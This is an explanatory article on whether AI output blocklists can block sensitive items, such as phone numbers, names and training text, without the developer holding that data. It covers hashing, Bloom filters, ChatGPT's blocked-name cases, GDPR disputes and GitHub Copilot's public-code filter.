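# Whether AI output blocklists can work without the developer holding the sensitive data

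## What a blocklist has to store

An output filter checks what an AI system produces before the user sees it. Many filters look for a kind of content, such as violent pictures or instructions for making weapons. Others look for particular items, such as one person's name, a secret key, a photograph or a passage from a novel. To stop a particular item, the filter needs a blocklist, a list of the items it must recognise, and somebody has to hold that list. Items are often on the list because they are sensitive. Critics of large databases call such a collection a honeypot, because a thief can find in one place what they would otherwise have to gather piece by piece.

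Blocklists long predate chatbots, and *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (Thomas, Meiklejohn and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard examples of what they contain: the internet addresses of spammers, the phone numbers of spam callers, known phishing sites, malicious files and abusive images. Most of these entries belong to wrongdoers, so a leak mainly helps them evade the filter. When a chatbot company agrees to keep a private person's details out of its product, the entries belong to the person the filter protects, and a leak would expose the details it was meant to keep private.

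### A phone number that a chatbot should not give out

In August 2026, an angry customer of an online pharmacy messaged Fernando, a Spanish engineer, on WhatsApp to demand a refund. Google's Gemini Flash had given her his private number as the pharmacy's. *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono…* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that at least eight strangers called or wrote to him between August and October, including a woman asking about a gynaecological laser treatment and someone with an order of mangoes in Toledo. Most of the cases he could trace led back to Gemini Flash, and one to OpenAI's ChatGPT.

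Suppose Fernando asks both companies never to output his number again. They may have nothing to delete from their models' training data, because the number may never have been in it. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026) reports that the researcher José Hernández-Orallo thinks the models may have generated the number without any source, since language models do not produce digits perfectly at random and some combinations recur often. Google also suggested that the number was a hallucination, and an ordinary web search for it found nothing.

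A general rule against giving out private phone numbers would need no list, and some chatbots already behave as if they follow such a rule. When the Gizmodo reporter Matt Novak asked several of them for his own contact details in May 2026, Grok, Claude and Perplexity refused to give his phone number, while ChatGPT supplied contact details. But the rule doesn't cover Fernando's case, because the users were asking Gemini about a pharmacy, a bicycle shop and a car wash, not for a private number. A chatbot that refused to give phone numbers for shops would be of little use, so the company has to block Fernando's number specifically, whoever the model says it belongs to. To do that, the company must be able to recognise the number, and the obvious way is to store it.

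OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* describes the company's procedure for such requests. The applicant must supply the details that appear in ChatGPT's answers, such as a name, email address or phone number. OpenAI does not explain there how it then keeps those details out.

Direct marketing ran into the same paradox earlier. *Right to object*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, has been under review since June 2025. It advises that when someone tells a company to stop sending advertisements, in most cases it is better to suppress the person's details than to erase them, which means keeping "just enough information" to respect the objection in future. The ASA, which regulates British advertising, explains that if a company deletes the details, it may acquire them again with its next mailing list and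 no longer know that the person objected. The problem is more acute with a language model, which can generate the same digits again at any time.

### From generated text to refusal

In outline, a filter for phone numbers checks the model's reply as the model produces it, a few characters at a time. The filter holds back enough text to spot any run of digits long enough to be a phone number. It then puts those digits in a standard form by dropping spaces, dashes and brackets and adding the country code. If the list holder has transformed the stored entries, the filter transforms the number in the same way. Then it looks up the result in the list. If nothing matches, the text goes on to the user. If there is a match, the filter cuts the reply short, removes the number or puts a refusal in its place.

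Because the check comes last, it works regardless of where the number came from. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT may search the web while composing an answer, so a reply can include a personal detail from a page the system has just fetched. An output filter catches that detail too, whereas removing personal data from the training set does not keep it out of the reply.

A blocklist can make two kinds of error. It can flag an item that is not on the list, such as a real pharmacy's number (a false match), or let through a listed item or a near copy of one (a missed match). How often each occurs depends largely on the form in which the list holder stores the entries.

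### Readable text, hashes, salts and keys

The simplest blocklist stores each sensitive item as readable text. This is also the most flexible format, because software can compare the original item with the AI's output in any way the developer programs, allowing for misspellings, changed word order or missing digits. However, anyone who copies the list can read every item on it.

The usual first improvement is to store a cryptographic hash of the item, a fixed-length string that a mathematical function computes from it. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to run a good hash function backwards. In a 2024 example from staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the fictional number 123-456-7890 becomes 2813448ce6316cb70b38fa29c8c64130. A company can store that string, delete the number and still recognise the number when it turns up, by hashing each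 candidate and comparing the hashes.

Two hashes either match exactly or don't match at all. If the same number is written as (123) 456-7890, the function returns a completely different string. A filter that hashed the model's text unchanged would miss the reformatted number, so the filter standardises candidates before hashing them. This works well for phone numbers, because countries publish numbering plans and each number has one full international form. Photographs and paragraphs have no such standard form, and one altered pixel or extra comma changes the hash. The benefit of exact matching is that false matches are very rare. They require a collision, which is when two different inputs have the same hash. With a modern function such as SHA-256, which produces 256-bit hashes, nobody expects ever to see one by accident.

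A salt is a random value that the list holder mixes into an item before hashing it, and normally stores next to the result. It prevents an attacker from hashing every plausible phone number once and using the saved table against every list that relies on the same hash function.

A keyed hash also mixes in a random value, but the list holder keeps this value, the key, secret and stores it separately from the list. A thief who copies only the list cannot test guesses, because hashing a guess requires the key.

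### Guessable items

Whether a hash protects an item depends on how many possible values the item has. There are 10 billion ten-digit numbers, so a machine that computes a billion hashes a second can hash them all in ten seconds. An attacker who has stolen a list of hashed ten-digit numbers can identify them by matching hashes, without reversing the hash function.

A home computer can reach that speed. In *Contact Discovery in Mobile Messengers*, Hagen, Weinert and colleagues calculated that about 118 billion mobile numbers could be registered worldwide. They then used one consumer graphics card to hash every number and check the results against a batch of a million hashes. This took about 65 seconds with the older function SHA-1 and about 300 seconds with SHA-256. An attacker could therefore recover a million hashed mobile numbers from anywhere in the world in about five minutes. The United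 States has only about 506 million registrable mobile numbers, which the machine in the example above could try in half a second.

A blocklist might also include long random keys, which programs use as passwords to one another and which a company might well want a coding assistant never to print. A key with 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and the same machine would need roughly 10²² years to try them all. A plain hash of such a key is therefore a good blocklist entry.

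Most of what private individuals want blocked is relatively easy to guess. US Social Security numbers have only nine digits, so an attacker can hash every possible number in one second, and FTC staff put the time needed to recover real ones at "a matter of seconds". Names can be guessed from directories. There are too many possible email addresses to try them all, but an attacker who already has a long list of real addresses need only hash those. Similarly, after the counselling service BetterHelp sent Facebook the hashed email addresses of people seeking therapy, the FTC alleged that Facebook could undo the hashing and that BetterHelp knew this.

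A salt does not change this if the attacker knows it. Someone who steals the list usually does, because the filter needs the salt for every lookup and so stores it nearby. If the whole list shares one salt, the attacker puts it in front of each guess and finishes in the same ten seconds. If each entry has its own salt, the attacker has to start again for each one, so a million entries take ten million seconds, or about 116 days on one machine. Fernando's entry alone still takes ten seconds. Separate salts also slow the filter, which has to hash every candidate once per entry.

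Deliberately slow hash functions involve a similar trade-off. If one hash takes a tenth of a second, computing 10 billion takes about 32 years on a single processor but under twelve days on a thousand rented ones. The filter also has to spend a tenth of a second on each candidate in each reply.

Hashing with a secret key protects the numbers better, as long as the key stays secret. But the machine that runs the filter must be able to use the key, either directly or through another machine, so anyone who controls the filter machine can still hash all 10 billion numbers. A keyed hash therefore strongly protects the numbers from an outsider who steals a backup of the list, but it doesn't protect them from the company that runs the filter unless somebody else keeps the key.

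### Perceptual hashes

For pictures, list holders use a different kind of fingerprint called a perceptual hash, which is meant to stay the same, or nearly the same, when someone resizes an image, compresses it or adds a watermark. The software first converts the picture to a standard size, often in greyscale, then extracts features such as brightness gradients and turns them into a string of numbers. It compares two pictures by measuring the distance between their strings and declares a match if the distance is below a threshold. Two different pictures can therefore collide even if their hashes are close but not identical.

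Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measured this tradeoff for PhotoDNA, the Microsoft function that many large platforms use to find known images of child abuse. They ran it on 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, among which they had identified at least 4,629 duplicates or near duplicates that should match.

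| PhotoDNA distance threshold | Near copies missed | Pairs of different pictures that matched |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 24.1% | 1 |
| 175 | 17.8% | 32 |

Earlier studies reported that thresholds in this range miss under 1% of copies and produce no false matches. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also found no false matches on a separate set of photographs without people. Faces are harder to distinguish, presumably because portraits share so much of their composition.

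The 202,599 pictures form about 20.5 billion pairs, so one false match is a very low rate per comparison. But a filter compares every picture it checks with every entry on the list. At that rate, a list of a million entries would wrongly stop about one picture in 20,000. At the looser threshold, it would wrongly stop about one in 640. These figures show only the scale of the problem, because the first rests on a single false match and real traffic contains much besides portraits.

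A fingerprint that survives cropping and compression is also less secret, because it has to preserve something of what the picture looks like. This allows hash inversion, which is recovering an input or an approximation of it from its hash, without guessing. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel cite earlier work in which neural networks partly reconstructed images from their PhotoDNA hashes.

### Three places where data can leak

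Hashes, salts and keys apply only to the stored list. A blocklist can also reveal its contents in two other places, where better storage doesn't help.

A user who can get a particular number into a chatbot's reply, and see whether the reply comes through, learns something about whether that number is on the blocklist. This is a membership leak. Messaging apps have the same kind of leak, because they let a user check which phone numbers in an address book belong to other users. Hagen and colleagues used 100 accounts over 25 days to check every registrable US mobile number on Signal, and found its 2.5 million American users. The interface they queried compared hashes, but this didn't stop them because they never needed to see the stored list. Query limits can slow this kind of search. Telegram's were so strict that 20 accounts could check only 100,000 numbers in 20 days.

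Revealing only whether a phone number is on a list can be enough to do harm. *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (2025) points to countries that ban certain messaging apps, such as China and Myanmar, where a known person could face serious consequences just because their number is registered. A stalker who found a number on a chatbot's blocklist would learn that it is probably real and that its owner has taken trouble to hide it.

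Removal requests also contain sensitive data. To have a phone number removed from ChatGPT's answers, the applicant sends OpenAI the number, links to the chats in which it appeared, detailed reasons, proof of identity such as a government-issued document, and a contact address. OpenAI then weighs the request case by case, considering among other things the person's role in public life, any criminal convictions and whether the information concerns health or religion. A reviewer can't assess these from a hash, so the file exists in readable form before anyone hashes the number, and it may be far more revealing than the blocklist entry.

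### What cryptography can hide from the developer

If the items on a hashed blocklist are guessable, the developer (the company that builds or runs the AI system) can recover them from their hashes. Another approach is to give the list, or the key to it, to somebody else and let the two sides compare items without showing each other what they hold. Most such comparisons use one of two kinds of protocol. In an oblivious pseudorandom function (OPRF), a server applies its secret key to a user's item without seeing the item. Private set intersection (PSI) finds the items that two lists share without revealing the rest of either list.

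Suppose an outside body holds the blocklist, and a perfect cryptographic protocol lets the developer learn only whether its model's output contains a listed item. If there is a match and the developer sees a phone number in the output, it knows that number is on the list. No protocol can prevent this as long as the developer can read its model's outputs and has to act on the result. Cryptography can at most hide the entries that have not matched yet. Those may still be most of the list, and a person whose number no model ever produces is completely protected from the developer.

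The list stays secret from the developer only if the developer checks nothing but genuine outputs. Otherwise, it could submit all 10 billion possible phone numbers and learn which are listed. The list holder can limit the rate of checks, but the limit must allow for normal use. If a popular chatbot writes ten million phone numbers a day, a limit high enough to check them all would also let a dishonest developer test every possible number in 1,000 days.

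Another obstacle is the amount of computation required. Thomas and colleagues explain that with a single server, the work for each private query grows in proportion to the length of the list. Several earlier systems kept this work manageable by revealing part of the item's hash, so that the server could search a smaller portion of the list.

### Four questions for every case

Systems as different as a chatbot's list of blocked names and a phone maker's scheme for matching photographs can be compared by asking the same four questions about each.

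1. **Who holds what?** This covers the list, any salt or key, the originals from which someone computed the hashes, and the request files. It also covers the outputs: a developer that sends its model's replies to an outside list holder for checking has protected the list by exposing its users' conversations.
2. **What can a holder or a thief recover?** Hagen and colleagues name four parties who might try to reverse stored hashes: the service provider itself, an insider such as an administrator, an intruder, and an authority that compels the provider to hand over its data. A key in a separate building may stop the intruder and do nothing about the court order.
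3. **What do the filter's answers reveal, and to whom?** Users, the developer and the list holder each see a different part of the exchange. The number of questions each may ask matters as much as what a single answer gives away.
4. **What does the filter catch, and what does it miss?** A list of exact hashes may be safe to store and useless against a cropped photograph. A filter that tolerates changes will sometimes stop the wrong item, and somebody then has to look at the item to find out.

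## The names ChatGPT would not say

In April 2023, the Australian mayor Brian Hood threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation. ChatGPT had named him as a guilty party in a foreign bribery scandal of the early 2000s, but he had been the whistleblower. About a month later, according to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*, a commenter on the site pointed out that ChatGPT broke on the name "Brian Hood". Binns and Edwards (2024) write in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* that Hood did sue and apparently dropped the case in February 2024, but the Ars Technica reporter Benj Edwards refers to a settlement.

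In a similar case in 2023, the privacy advocate Alexander Hanff asked OpenAI to erase his data from its model after ChatGPT told people that he was dead. By his account, OpenAI instead filtered his name, so that ChatGPT no longer responded to prompts that mentioned him. Hanff considered this inadequate and demanded that OpenAI delete GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which it does not seem to have done.

These filters attracted little attention until the end of November 2024, when users discovered that the name "David Mayer" stopped ChatGPT from responding normally. According to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, if the name appeared anywhere in a prompt, even in the middle of a conversation, ChatGPT replied "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. Within days, users had a list of six names that had this effect.

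| Name | Probable person | Known complaint about ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Australian mayor | Threatened to sue in 2023 |
| Jonathan Turley | US law professor | Wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment claim against him |
| Guido Scorza | Italian data protection expert | Explained on X in 2023 how to have ChatGPT's data about oneself deleted |
| Jonathan Zittrain | Harvard law professor | None; he does not know why his name is on the list |
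| David Faber | Unclear | None known |
| David Mayer | Unclear | None known |

By the following Tuesday ChatGPT could say "David Mayer" again, but the other five names still produced the error, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*.

### What OpenAI has confirmed

At the time, OpenAI explained only one of the six names, David Mayer, which it said one of its tools had flagged by mistake. The same error appeared for every name, which suggested to reporters that OpenAI had hard-coded a list of names into software around the model rather than training the model to avoid them. 404 Media found that disguising "David Mayer" in the prompt made no difference, which suggests that the software checked ChatGPT's replies as well as users' prompts.

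Some of the other evidence was weak. When The Independent asked ChatGPT for an explanation, the chatbot suggested privacy concerns, biased data and a problem with its filters, but a language model cannot inspect the software that checks its output. Benj Edwards wrote that the filter dated from April 2023 and was meant to stop ChatGPT from making things up about people. When Techdirt called this speculation, he replied in the comments that OpenAI reads his articles and had not disputed them. But OpenAI was also leaving other reporters' questions unanswered that week, so its failure to dispute his account is weak evidence that he was right.

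Much firmer evidence came from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), conducted with its counterparts in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. OpenAI told the regulators that if it can't correct a false statement about someone, it adds the person's verified details, such as their name, to a blocklist. Filters then look for those details in both prompts and replies.

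So the reporters were right that OpenAI has a list of names to block. But the procedure OpenAI described to the regulators starts with a request from the person concerned. Zittrain never asked OpenAI to block his name, and Turley told 404 Media that the company had never contacted him. At least some of the six names must have been added to the list for another reason. The regulators' description also does not specify whether OpenAI stores the names as readable text or as hashes. Hashing would protect them only slightly, because names can be guessed.

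### Finding the list from outside

Users found those six entries without seeing the list, by trying names and watching for the error. Names that didn't trigger it also helped test theories about why the others were blocked. 404 Media noticed that the *New York Times* had cited work by both Turley and Zittrain in its copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, so it tried the names of several other writers cited there. None triggered the error, which made the lawsuit an unlikely explanation for the blocks.

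The names were already public, but the blocks revealed that OpenAI had some reason to block them, and people soon began guessing why. A Reddit user suggested a motive for each person on the list. Others started five threads about David Mayer on a conspiracy forum, where many assumed that he was David Mayer de Rothschild, whose family has long been a target of antisemitic conspiracy theories. If OpenAI's explanation is correct, a software error prompted all of this speculation.

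This guesswork succeeded because several of the six were prominent people who had complained in public. A stranger would have no reason to try a private person's name. But an employer or former partner who knows the name could learn from a single question that this person has probably asked OpenAI to remove something.

### Namesakes and interrupted conversations

A filter that matches a name blocks output about everyone who has it. Techdirt's best guess was that the blocked David Mayer was a theatre historian living in Britain, who had been mistaken on terrorist watch lists for a Chechen member of ISIS who sometimes used the same name. If that guess is right, he had already suffered from lists that didn't distinguish between people with the same name, and was then put on a blocklist with the same fault.

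Better matching software would not help, because the name in the reply is identical to the name on the list. Binns and Edwards mention a chatbot that attributed a convicted terrorist's crimes to an aerospace professor because both men were called Jeffrey Battle. Blocking the name would stop the false accusation, but it would also hide accurate information about both men.

OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it takes shared names into account and blocks information only if it can verify that the information relates uniquely to the person asking. This reduces false matches but leaves some people with common names unprotected. The regulators noted that OpenAI had given them no evidence of how often it manages to link a requester to the information.

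The 2024 filter also ended the whole conversation whenever it matched a name, so anyone who could introduce a listed name into someone else's session could cut that session off. Removing only the name, or the sentence containing it, would have been less disruptive.

A name filter also misses replies that identify someone without naming them, such as one that refers to a mayor by his town and office. Binns and Edwards argue that filtering prompts for a name is not enough either. Small changes to a prompt can produce quite different answers, and the model's output is partly random, so a false statement about someone can appear when nobody has asked about them.

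OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it can now block a single detail about a public figure and leave the rest of the answer intact. However, a more precise filter needs a more revealing list. The list needs only Brian Hood's name to block every mention of him, but it would also have to refer in some way to the bribery case to block only the false claim about him.

Another new measure is meant to correct answers rather than suppress them. After someone asks for a correction, OpenAI can steer the model towards searching the web whenever a prompt concerns that person. OpenAI must still keep a record of which names should trigger a search, and the measure will help most when accurate information is available online.

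### The file behind each entry

Anyone, with or without a ChatGPT account, can ask OpenAI to remove their details through its privacy portal, either themselves or through an authorised representative. Each request must contain chat links, reasons and proof of identity, and OpenAI advises applicants to include any web addresses that ChatGPT cited. If they say something is untrue, they should send reliable evidence, because OpenAI does not investigate disputed facts itself.

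OpenAI then weighs the person's privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest, and no single factor is decisive. It considers how old the information is, whether it comes from an official source, whether the person was a child when it was created or published, and how it affects the person's private life, safety and future opportunities. To make a strong case, applicants may have to tell OpenAI about an old conviction, an illness or a violent former partner, even if ChatGPT has never mentioned it.

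The file for a blocking request can be much more sensitive than the name to be blocked. The Austrian privacy organisation noyb (2025) filed a complaint on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile. When Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and was serving 21 years in prison. He has never been charged with a crime, but ChatGPT correctly stated his home town and the number of his sons. To block his name, OpenAI would need to store only its three words. Under the 2026 procedure, his request would also contain an identity document, a link to the murder story and an account of what was false in it, which would probably include correct information about his children.

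OpenAI has good reasons to ask for most of this. If it did not check identities, people could have their critics' or rivals' names removed, and without a link to the chat its staff would struggle to find the statement. But neither reason justifies keeping the documents after OpenAI has reached a decision. Its page on removal requests doesn't say how long the company keeps the request or the identity document.

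The Canadian regulators found that OpenAI had released GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without a finished policy on how long to keep personal information. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), the company has since adopted formal retention and deletion schedules for personal information related to ChatGPT. The overview does not include the retention periods. Quebec's regulator still considers the retention problem unresolved.

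OpenAI probably has to keep each blocklist entry for years. It responds to deletion requests partly by filtering the person's details out of future training runs, so it has to keep those details for as long as it trains models. It now masks much of the personal information in its training data, but it still collects and keeps the unmasked originals. For someone whose details came from the web, the blocklist is a small addition to a vast store that may already contain them. But for Fernando, the Spanish engineer whose phone number the chatbots may have generated by chance, the removal request might be the first record a company has that the number belongs to him.

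### The law on remembering whom to forget

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected (Article 16) and, in some cases, to have personal data erased (Article 17). Article 21 lets them object to a company's use of their data. The company must then stop using it for direct marketing, but can sometimes continue using it for other purposes if it shows compelling grounds.

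The GDPR allows suppression lists, the minimal records that the ICO advises marketers to keep of people who have objected. Article 17 does not require a company to erase data that it needs to comply with a legal obligation, such as respecting an objection. But the company may keep only what it needs for that purpose, and the GDPR still applies to hashed entries as long as the company can link them to people.

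ChatGPT's blocklist can be defended in much the same way. Keeping the identity document and the reasons for the request is harder to justify, because the filter never uses them.

A marketer can delete a customer's record and keep only the entry on the suppression list, but OpenAI continues to run the model that generated the false statement after adding a name to its blocklist. The main dispute between OpenAI and noyb is whether this satisfies the law.

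### Blocking versus erasure

noyb filed its first complaint about ChatGPT in Austria in April 2024, on behalf of an unnamed public figure. The organisation's founder, Max Schrems, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. ChatGPT had given the wrong date of birth for him, and OpenAI said that it couldn't correct it. According to noyb, the company said that the only way to stop the error was to block all information about him, which would violate the public's right to be informed about a public figure. Schrems therefore got neither a correction nor a block.

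noyb argues in *AI hallucinations* (2025), the statement that accompanied Holmen's complaint, that when OpenAI blocks an answer, the false information "still remains in the system", and that the GDPR applies to data a company uses internally as well as to data it discloses. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT had begun searching the web for information about people and had stopped calling Holmen a murderer. noyb complained anyway because the false data might still be in the model and Holmen could not check.

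Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University Grenoble Alpes, defends blocking in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He argues that companies can respect people's rights by controlling what an AI system produces, much as search engines remove links from their results on request. Before writing about someone, the system could check whether the company has approved a removal request from that person. Christakis considers this more practical than retraining the model repeatedly, which would be costly and might not work.

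The disagreement depends largely on whether the model contains anything to erase. In a 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models do not contain personal data. On this view, a model stores fragments of words and the statistical relationships between them, not records about individuals. If so, people can exercise their rights over what a chatbot writes but not over the model itself, and a good output filter could be a complete remedy.

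Binns and Edwards call the Hamburg argument misleading. They point out that models often store a whole name, such as "Obama", as one unit and use the surrounding words to work out which person a name refers to. Converting data into numbers does not make it anonymous. Encrypted text, for instance, is still personal data for someone who has the key. Binns and Edwards also cite research that traced particular facts to particular parts of a GPT model.

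They accept, however, that Hamburg may be right about people with no online presence. If a model writes "Mia Müller has lied" only because its training data linked both "Mia" and "Müller" to liars, the sentence may not refer to any real person, even if people called Mia Müller exist.

Holmen's case is hard to place between these positions. The model may have assembled the story that he killed his sons from other crimes rather than storing it, in which case there is no single false record to delete. It got his home town and number of sons right, which suggests that it had some information about him, but this could be coincidence, since Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities and having three sons is not especially rare.

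OpenAI says that if its model does contain false information about Holmen, it cannot remove that information. The company told the Canadian regulators that training adjusts billions of numbers over many steps, each of which depends on those before it. No index shows which document changed which number. noyb itself says that, with current knowledge, only retraining the whole model could guarantee complete erasure.

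In Holmen's complaint, though, noyb makes the more modest request that the Norwegian regulator order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model (train it further) to give accurate answers about him. It also asks for temporary limits on the use of his data during the investigation, and suggests a fine. OpenAI says it already tries fine-tuning in some cases before resorting to the blocklist. But fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that the old information is gone, so it only partly addresses noyb's own objection to blocking.

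### Decisions so far

European regulators have been slow to take a position. The Austrian authority tried to settle Schrems's complaint, then passed it to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European headquarters. noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed it as pending about 19 months after filing. According to noyb, Ireland's regulator had also taken over Holmen's complaint by June 2025. Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* reported in October 2026 that the Irish authority was still handling it.

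In 2024 Italy's regulator issued the only European fine against OpenAI over ChatGPT's launch. The €15 million fine was mainly over the company's legal basis for training on personal data, its lack of transparency, a data breach it had not properly reported and missing age checks. A court in Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that the court had not yet published its reasons and that the regulator could still appeal. The fine did not concern blocking, so the ruling may leave noyb's question open.

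The Canadian regulators have gone further, finding that OpenAI had not given people an adequate way to correct or delete their information in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but accepting that blocking "might indeed be the only viable alternative to correction", given how language models work. The federal regulator was satisfied with OpenAI's newer measures and declared these parts of the complaint conditionally resolved, on the understanding that the company would keep looking for better solutions. Its decision does not settle the European dispute, because Canadian privacy law contains no explicit right to have personal information deleted.

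## Filters that stop a model repeating its training text

OpenAI's name filter looks for a limited set of people. Other output filters check replies against a much longer list, which can include nearly all of the model's training text. Language models memorise some of this text and can repeat it word for word, so a developer worried about copyright or private data may want to block all such repetition. The developer already has the text, with or without a filter, but the filter's behaviour may reveal some of it to users.

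### Copilot's check against public code

GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site for storing and sharing code, sells a coding assistant called Copilot. Users can set Copilot to block suggestions that match public code. GitHub says that most Copilot products then compare each suggestion and its surrounding code, about 150 characters, with public code on GitHub, and withhold the suggestion if they find "a match, or a near match". For people who get Copilot through their employer, the employer controls this setting.

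GitHub's blocklist is an index of all public repositories (project folders) on GitHub. It covers billions of files, and GitHub allows only 10 to 20 milliseconds for each check. The index leaves out private repositories and code published elsewhere. GitHub refreshes it every few months, so the filter can miss recent code and still match deleted code. Typically, under 1% of code suggestions match anything in the index.

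A thief would gain little from an index of public code, with the partial exception of code that has since been deleted. If a programmer publishes a password by mistake and then removes it, the password may stay in the index until the next refresh.

If users choose Allow, Copilot shows them the web address and licence of any matching code, a feature that GitHub (2023) first offered in a private test. This notice reveals what is on the list, which is its purpose when the list is public code. If the list held private phone numbers, revealing them this way would be seriously harmful.

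GitHub also offers its matching service to other developers through Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety. Those developers don't need an index of their own, but they have to send their model's output to Microsoft for checking.

The Block setting does not cover all of Copilot's newer products. In February 2026, GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) announced that the coding agent, which works on tasks in the background, would highlight matching code in its logs but not block it, even for customers who had chosen Block. According to GitHub's *Application card* for its agents, Copilot's command-line tool and its app builder, Spark, may also produce matching code under the Block setting, and Spark does not link to the original. As programmers give more work to agents, the setting will cover a smaller share of the code that Copilot writes.

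### Checking every token

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) set out to study this kind of filter in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*. GitHub had not published the details of its matching method, so they built their own filter, called memorization-free decoding.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and picks one. Before the model adds that token to the reply, the filter checks whether the token and the nine before it match any entry in a list of ten-token runs from the training data. If they do, the filter sets the token's probability to zero and the model picks another.

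A simpler filter would compare the model's finished reply with the training text and have the model try again if they matched. Ippolito and colleagues point out two weaknesses. A model that assigns a very high probability to a memorised passage may produce it again on every attempt. And if a reply begins with copied text but then departs from it, the reply as a whole matches nothing, so the filter misses the copied part.

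A filter that matches short runs of tokens would block ordinary phrases, while one that matches only long runs would let short copied passages through. Even with ten tokens, the filter blocked "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog." Long names can also fill ten tokens, and the list included the name of Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the ruler of Dubai.

The problem was worse in other languages. The models in the study had a vocabulary designed for English, which splits foreign words into more pieces, so ten tokens cover less text. In the Russian version of one language benchmark, 42.9% of the ten-token runs in the correct answers were on the list, compared with 4.7% in the English version. Most of these are genuine matches, because the phrases do occur in the training data, but the list contains a great deal of text that nobody needs to block.

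### How a Bloom filter works

The training data in the study came to about 800 gigabytes, too much to search before generating each token. Ippolito and colleagues therefore used a Bloom filter, a compact structure that can test whether an item is on a list without storing the item. *Extending the Applicability of Bloom Filters by Relaxing their Parameter Constraints* (Walther, Mansour and Werner, 2025) describes the standard version, which begins as a row of *m* bits, all set to 0.

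1. To add an item, the list holder runs it through *k* different hash functions. Each function gives a position in the row, and the list holder sets the bit at that position to 1. A bit that is already 1 stays 1.
2. To check an item, the software computes its *k* positions in the same way. If any of those bits is 0, the item is definitely not on the list, because adding it would have set them all to 1.
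3. If all the bits are 1, the item is probably on the list. However, other items may have set those bits between them, which produces a false match.

In a filter with a row of 20 bits, all initially 0, three hash functions give each item three positions. One listed item sets bits 2, 7 and 15 to 1, and another sets bits 7, 11 and 18. An item with positions 4, 7 and 11 cannot be on the list, because bit 4 is still 0. An item with positions 2, 11 and 18 matches even though nobody added it, because the two listed items set those bits.

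A Bloom filter never misses an exact copy of a listed item. The rate of false matches depends on how full the row is. Adding *n* items means setting a bit *kn* times, and each time the chance of hitting any particular bit is 1/*m*. The chance that a bit is still 0 at the end is therefore (1 − 1/*m*)^(*kn*), or approximately e^(−*kn*/*m*). A false match requires all *k* bits to be 1, so:

false-match rate ≈ (1 − e^(−*kn*/*m*))^*k*

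A Bloom filter's false-positive rate is lowest when the number of hash functions, *k*, is about 0.69 times the number of bits per item, which leaves half the bits at 0. With ten bits per item, the best *k* is seven, which gives a rate of 0.8%, usually rounded to 1%. With 20 bits per item, the rate falls to about one in 15,000. Each item takes up the same space whatever its length, whether it is a phone number or a chapter of a novel.

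To save space, Ippolito and colleagues listed only runs that occurred at least ten times in the training data, because models are most likely to memorise repeated text. The resulting filter took up 1.6 gigabytes, compared with 40.5 gigabytes for a filter listing every run. One processor core could make 10,000 lookups in about 50 milliseconds.

With a false-match rate of 1% and one lookup per token, the filter will wrongly block about one token in a hundred. This does little harm in ordinary prose, because the model can usually find another word. But if the filter forces the model to change one digit of a phone number, the new number may belong to someone else.

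### Stealing a Bloom filter

Someone who steals a Bloom filter cannot read the items directly but can test guesses against it. *Adversarially Robust Bloom Filters* (Tirmazi, 2025) cites several studies that recovered the contents of Bloom filters from their stored bits with high probability. One proposed defence uses a secret key, but Tirmazi says it gives no meaningful privacy if the items are easy to guess.

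False matches partly hide the real entries in a Bloom filter. Suppose a filter holds a million ten-digit phone numbers at ten bits each. A thief who tests all 10 billion possible numbers will get the million real ones and about 82 million false matches, so only about one match in 80 is real. With 20 bits per number, there would be fewer than 700,000 false matches, and most of the thief's results would be correct. A list holder who wants this protection therefore has to accept frequent false matches. Even then, a thief with a directory of numbers in use could discard many of them.

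### A false sense of privacy

Memorization-free decoding stopped almost all exact copies in a test by Ippolito and colleagues. They gave a language model from the open GPT-Neo family the openings of passages from its training data. It continued more than 12,000 of them word for word without the filter and only four with it. Those four weren't on the filter's list because they occurred fewer than ten times in the training data.

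However, the filter often let near copies through. After a blocked token, the model sometimes made a spelling mistake, changed the punctuation or replaced "and" with "&", then continued the memorised passage. In some failures, the model changed only about one token in ten, and many of these outputs were lists of numbers. In 0.16% of cases, the filter made the output noticeably more similar to the original.

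Models also often produce near copies when there is no filter. When Ippolito and colleagues counted close copies as well as exact ones, they found up to twice as many memorised passages. They measured closeness by overlap in wording, which they warn could count too many passages or too few.

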